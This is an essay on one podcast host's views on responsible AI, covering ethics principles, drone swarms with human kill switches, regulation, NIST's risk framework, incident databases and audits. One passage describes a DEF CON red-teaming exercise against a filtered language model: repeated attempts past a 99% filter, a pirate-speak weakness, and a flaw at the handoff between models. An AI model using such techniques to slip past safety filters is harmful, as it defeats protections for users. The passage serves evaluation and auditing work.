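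Whitenack had raised a more basic doubt in the ethics episode when he recommended *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, a paper by Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. Mittelstadt (2019) compared AI development with medicine because the principles of AI ethics closely resemble those of medical ethics. He argued that medicine can make principles work because it has four things AI development lacks: a common aim, with a duty to put the patient first; a long professional history; proven methods for turning principles into practice; and strong accountability, including the power to take away a doctor's license.

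Benson tries to supply the methods with his sequence. Some of Mittelstadt's evidence supports him. A meta-analysis found that codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless organizations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. Benson says a good deal about embedding principles but very little about enforcing them. He asks how a company will know that it is complying, but not who has the authority to stop a launch or what happens to a manager who ignores the answer.

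The first step also looks harder than the word "mapping" suggests. Mittelstadt argues that translating a principle into a rule requires new value judgments at each stage, and that agreement on the principle doesn't justify the rule. One such judgment is the choice between equal selection rates and equal true-positive rates, and whoever makes it should record their reasons so that others can challenge them.

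No internal process can create the missing duty to put somebody else first. Mittelstadt points out that developers work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders. A company can follow all five of Benson's steps without changing that. One of Mittelstadt's proposals is to license the developers of high-risk systems. Whitenack said the idea scared him a little. Benson took no position on licensing and treated it as one option in a wider discussion of regulation that still had to happen.

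*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, the latest from August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing was mostly improvised, and some developers discovered biases by accident. Studies since 2023 describe established testing procedures, specialist jobs and mandatory checklists. Some companies include good documentation in their employees' performance targets. Companies have therefore built a good part of what Benson described in 2020.

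More than 120 of the studies report that companies put this work behind other AI development, and more than 120 report that even the people responsible for it often lack the necessary expertise. That lack of expertise is a problem for Benson's hope that tools would let non-specialists do the checking. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the results to defend their model. Others deleted the column for sex and assumed they had dealt with the bias, although a model can often infer sex from other data. It would be safer for a specialist to choose the metric and threshold for each kind of system, and for non-specialists to run the test and report failures.

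Nobody yet knows how much these policies, checks and tools have reduced harm. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show that a company has a checklist and that employees say they use it. Finding out whether the checklist leads to fairer treatment of job applicants would require comparing the decisions of similar systems built with and without it.

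### Human operators "on the loop"

Benson's fourth step assumes that people can intervene when a system goes wrong, which is harder to satisfy in his later work on swarms of drones and robots. Speaking only for himself, he read out a definition of swarming in Practical AI's *Agentic AI for Drone & Robotic Swarming* (July 2025). A longer version followed in *Chris on AI, autonomous swarming, home automation and Rust!* (November 2025). In both, a swarm is many fully autonomous machines that coordinate their movements and make decisions as a single entity, with no machine in charge and with "human operators on-the-loop".

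On Practical AI, Benson used package deliveries to explain the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. A person in the loop makes each individual decision. The drone waits at the front door until somebody confirms that the area is clear, then drops the package. A person on the loop gives a swarm of drones a mission, such as delivering a batch of packages to a neighborhood, and supervises. The swarm decides which drone carries what, and how several of them can lift a 60-pound package together.

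In the July episode of Practical AI, Benson explained the change by saying that there may be too many machines for one person to track, so the human approves or rejects what the swarm decides, or recalls the swarm altogether. A simple calculation supports this. If 20 drones each make one decision a minute and a person needs ten seconds to check each decision, checking them all would take more than three people working without a break. With one person on the loop, most of the decisions would go unchecked.

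In a November interview with Benson, Jerod Santo imagined a swarm of cleaning robots that decides a bathroom would be cleaner without its dirty toilet. Benson said this called for technical guardrails and a human with a figurative "kill button". Adam Stacoviak asked how to stop robots from following instructions so literally without a kill button. Benson said AI systems could help put guardrails around other AI systems, but admitted, "I don't have the magic bullet on that". He said responsible people would add as much safety as they could, and there would still be mistakes.

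A kill button works only if the operator notices the problem in time and the command gets through. Benson suggests using swarms in disaster areas, where communications may be too poor for central control. A stop command needs much less bandwidth than steering every robot, but it still needs a connection. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether a swarm that loses contact should stop, return or carry on, and Benson's definition does not cover this.

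It also doesn't settle who is accountable for the harm. The operator had a button but may also have had 20 drones to watch. Other people designed the guardrails, and somebody decided that one operator was enough. Under the Defense Department's "governable" principle, a system must have a way to be deactivated, which the button provides. Its "responsible" principle keeps people responsible for the system but doesn't establish which of these people should take the blame. Blaming the operator for everything would be unfair if the job never allowed enough time to check.

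Finding out what happened would be difficult too. Benson described swarms in which several machines analyze a situation and an election algorithm chooses which machine's result the others will follow. No central computer needs to hold a complete record of the decision. Investigators might have to collect logs from every machine, including any that crashed, and align the timestamps to tell which one made the mistake.

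## Answering to outsiders: standards, audits, law and the public

Benson's sequence leaves an organization to check itself. Since the podcast's first month he has also said that people outside the organization should have some influence over AI, though he rarely says how they would get it.

### A say for the people affected

In July 2018, Whitenack told Practical AI listeners that Chinese authorities were using facial recognition to find wanted people in the crowds at pop concerts. Benson said he was certainly not comfortable with that. He also mentioned the recent uproar over Amazon's facial recognition and American police, and said people in many countries had to react to governments using such technology "with or without oversight".

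Whitenack mentioned that the American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium on government use. Benson said "I agree", but he was answering Whitenack's broader remark that government use needed a lot of discussion, so his reply is weak evidence that he supported the moratorium. He asked for education, saying that most people heard about AI in the news every day and had no basis for judging it.

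Education would do little for the concertgoers, because even someone who understands how the camera matches faces can avoid it only by staying at home. Benson's 2019 test for shops, disclosure with a chance to opt out, doesn't work for police looking for suspects, and he didn't propose another.

In the 2020 ethics episode of Practical AI, Benson said that AI could affect most people in the world and that they "have a right to have a voice in it". He thought practitioners had a duty to explain the issues to the public objectively, and admitted that this conversation had not meaningfully started.

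Giving people a right to a voice demands more than educating them, because someone then has to listen. Yet the method for designing principles that Benson described in the same episode includes only the organization's own people. A company that took the right seriously could invite job applicants to the meeting on its hiring software and let them add cases to the list. It should also expect some distrust of its explanations, since the engineer who explains a product usually works for the company that sells it.

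### Law that trails the technology

Benson said in 2020 that AI developers were working in a world "largely devoid of legal frameworks and regulatory frameworks", though he conceded that listeners could name exceptions. He thought that laws should reflect a society's values, keep people safe and protect certain rights, and that they had largely failed to do so with AI.

After Whitenack compared a license for AI practitioners to those that doctors and pilots hold, Benson treated licensing as one option among others. One difficulty with the comparison is that a pilot flies the plane, whereas dozens of people may contribute to an AI system and a nontechnical manager may decide to release it. For licensing to work, the person who approves the release probably needs the license most.

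Existing law already covers some uses of AI. The discrimination law that Andrew Burt recommended as a starting point applies to hiring models as much as to hiring managers. Laws written specifically for AI have been slower to arrive. In Practical AI's *U.S. Congressman Beyer on AI challenges facing America and the World* (2026), Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, told Benson that a bipartisan task force had made 80 legislative recommendations and that Congress had acted on one, the Take It Down Act, which helps people get sexual images of themselves removed from websites. He said there were more than 700 pieces of state AI legislation.

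The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, but has postponed much of it. An amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

Since 2020, Benson has mostly expressed his own views on policy through the way he frames questions. In a March 2026 episode of Practical AI, he told Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, that he was confused to see the current administration go "both directions" on speed and caution. He also thought international agreement on AI safety seemed harder to reach now that relations between the United States and its allies were faltering. In May he told Beyer that the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, whatever its merits,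 never had a chance of working on its own because the world's interests were too diverse. He didn't tell either guest what rules he would propose.

He was more definite about the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Defense Department, which Beyer linked to the use of AI in autonomous weapons. Benson told Beyer on Practical AI that every company sets terms for its products, and a customer that dislikes them can choose another vendor. He called the affair "a normal business process that went off the wheels". His position is notable because he works for a defense contractor, and it would let a supplier refuse a military customer. Beyer replied that the department had turned straight to OpenAI, which was happy to provide what Anthropic would not. A vendor's terms can restrain a government where no law does, but only until a competitor offers looser terms.

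### NIST's framework and Benson's sequence

An organization can measure itself against a standard that outsiders helped to write even when no law applies. In the 2024 Practical AI episode *The path towards trustworthy AI*, Benson interviewed Elham Tabassi, chief AI advisor at the US standards agency NIST, about the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. Whitenack did not take part. The episode's listed chapters cover trust in technology and President Biden's executive order on AI, followed by an eight-minute chapter on getting started and a shorter one on tooling for AI teams. This order resembles Benson's own sequence, which also ends in tools, but the chapter titles aren't evidence of what he thought of the framework.

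In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her testimony to Congress in the autumn of 2023, Tabassi described the framework as voluntary and meant for organizations of any size. It defines trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. NIST developed it through workshops, public comments and drafts, and drew on a much broader range of people than the in-house committee in Benson's method, including companies, universities and consumer groups.

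The framework's recommendations fall under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In February 2026, Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, described a small case on Practical AI that shows how they work. A man received a traffic citation by mail, but the photograph showed a woman on foot in a shirt that said "knitter". A purse strap crossed the letters, and the camera had read them as his license plate.

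| Function | What it covers | What the camera's operator might do | Nearest part of Benson's sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Responsibilities, rules and procedures | Decide who can switch the camera off and how people can appeal | Principles and policies |
| Map | The system's setting and the harm it could do there | List everything in view with letters on it, such as shirts and shop signs | Working through use cases |
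| Measure | Tests of those risks | Count false readings in a month of footage from that street | Compliance |
| Manage | Decisions about what to do | Have a person look at each photograph before a fine goes out | Handling failures |

Benson and NIST use some terms differently, which could confuse anyone using both schemes. What Benson calls "governance" belongs mostly under NIST's "manage". He uses "mapping" to mean pairing principles with policies, while NIST uses it to mean studying a system in its surroundings.

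Another difference is that Benson starts with what the organization values, while NIST's mapping starts with the system and the people it might harm. A city could adopt "reliable" as a principle, tie it to a policy on calibrating cameras, and comply fully without considering pedestrians. Mapping makes the team more likely to consider them, although McGregor doubted that the people who made this camera had imagined such a shirt. The human check is the best protection here because it works even when nobody predicted the error.

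Tabassi told Congress that accuracy alone can't show whether an organization should deploy a system, and that tolerance for error falls as the possible harm rises. Suppose a camera takes a million readings a year and gets one in 100,000 wrong. If each error leads to a fine, ten people a year are wrongly fined. A city might accept that if they can cancel the fine with one phone call, but ten would be far too many if the same readings led to arrests.

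NIST's list includes privacy, so an organization that follows the framework has to consider it even if, like the operator of Benson's satellite, it would rather not. The framework leaves the definition of fairness open. Tabassi said standards of fairness are difficult to define because perceptions differ between cultures and uses.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than three months after the episode. The framework stayed in place because it did not depend on the order. Congress had asked for it in a law for the 2021 fiscal year, and NIST published it nine months before Biden signed the order. Beyer told Benson that Trump had also kept NIST's AI safety institute, with a new name and many of the same people. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, which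 would then mention fewer harms. Following the framework is still voluntary, but lawyers at Paul, Weiss said on the firm's podcast that companies may have a real reason to follow it where regulations cite it.

### What incident reports can show

In the February 2026 interview, Benson called himself a "neophyte" and asked McGregor to define safety and an incident. McGregor replied that the field has many overlapping terms, and that an incident is an event in which harm has taken place. He had avoided the word "accident" because some harm is intended. His definition, like Burt and Hall's, covers harm that a company expected.

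At the time, the database held more than 5,000 reports on more than 1,000 incidents. McGregor (2026) gave a newer total in the title of his May talk at a NIST workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Each incident has roughly five reports on average, so the number of reports partly measures how much attention an event received. The database also includes potential harms and near misses, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), where McGregor is a fellow.

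Benson asked how McGregor found his material when companies keep so much about their AI secret, and how the sources affected its usefulness. McGregor said most of it came from journalism, because reporters work hard to verify the basic facts, and that the decline of paid journalism had therefore hurt the database. Anyone can submit a report to the database, which gives the public a small part of the voice Benson wanted it to have. But people can report only the failures they know about, and a borrower may never learn that a faulty model rejected him.

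McGregor addressed the secrecy more directly in his May slides. A company needs a record of its accidents to improve its product, but that record also matters for its legal liability. He considers security flaws commercially simpler because companies already work together on them.

McGregor told Benson that the database can prove that a kind of incident happens but can hardly say how often. The number of reported incidents, *R*, depends on three things:

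*R = r × E × p*

Here *r* is the rate of harm per unit of use, *E* is the amount of use, and *p* is the share of harmful events that anyone reports. Suppose self-driving cars drive 1 million miles in their first year and crash ten times, and newspapers cover eight of the crashes. A few years later they drive 10 million miles and crash 40 times, but crashes are less newsworthy by then and newspapers cover only four. Reports have halved, crashes have quadrupled, and crashes per mile have fallen by 60%. Someone who saw only the reports could not tell that crashes had increased or that the cars had become safer to travel in.

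McGregor and his colleagues are trying to get around this with methods from public health, which he compared to looking for a virus in sewage. In the slides he concludes that such estimates are possible "but also super hard". He expects that reporting will eventually have to be mandatory. He mentioned that the EU's code of practice calls for reports of severe incidents, though this requirement had not taken effect when he spoke. Mandatory reports would raise *p* and make it steadier, but regulators would still have to ask companies for *E*, such as how many miles their cars drove or how many applicants their software scored.

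A team can use the database to prevent accidents without knowing how often incidents occur. McGregor compared it to aviation, where investigators record each crash to help the industry prevent a repeat. The single incident involving a woman in a knitter shirt is reason enough to test a traffic camera on clothing with words on it. In Benson's sequence, the group would naturally search for such incidents while working through its use cases.

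### What an audit adds to a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models. McGregor's example was BBQ, which measures bias in a language model's answers. He called it a great benchmark, but it was built for research, and a good score doesn't show that a model is unbiased in a particular company's software, where the prompts may be quite different.

An audit checks the evidence for a claim that somebody wants to rely on. If a balance sheet lists $10 million in the bank, McGregor said, the auditor asks the bank. His project on benchmarks examined how well their makers had guarded against a list of known failures. He said some of the evidence amounted to "trust me, bro", and the results overall were mixed.

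He also gave the example of a company that offers a model to teach remedial math to college students. A benchmark might show that the model solves most algebra problems. An auditor would want to know whether those problems had been in its training data, whether anyone had tried it with students at that level, and whether those students had learned anything. McGregor said that buyers currently have to run their own pilot program because they can't trust the seller's claims.

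Evidence of this kind has to be statistical, as McGregor learned at the hacker convention DEF CON. His team gave participants a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, protected by a second model that screened requests, and paid them to show that its documentation was wrong. Many submitted a single harmful answer. Benson asked why that wasn't enough. McGregor explained that if a filter stops 99% of bad requests, a hacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the developers learn nothing new from that success.

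The judges wanted a pattern, such as a filter that works far less well when the user talks like a pirate. If it stops only 70% of those requests, about six in 20 will get through, while a filter that worked as documented would rarely miss more than one in 20. The most profitable weakness was the handoff between the two models. Companies that test each component separately could easily overlook such a fault.

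Benson asked what third-party audits would do for a Fortune 500 or mid-sized company, and for an incident from the database that a third-party process would have changed. McGregor didn't name one. Instead he compared AI to finance, where investors expect audited accounts and have sometimes regretted doing without them. That explains why a company might want an audit, but it is weak evidence that AI audits prevent harm. Financial auditors have settled rules and can confirm balances with a bank, whereas McGregor acknowledged that the science of establishing whether a general-purpose model is safe is still "a work in progress". His institute also promotes such audits, so he has a stake in the answer.

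For a mid-sized company, the most useful audit is probably one of the model it buys. Such a company rarely has the access or staff to check the developer's claims, and one audit could serve thousands of customers. The company would still have to test the model in its own product, since no auditor of a general-purpose model can anticipate every use.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Until someone sets minimum requirements for a developer's internal controls, auditors can describe those controls but have no agreed basis for judging whether they are good enough.
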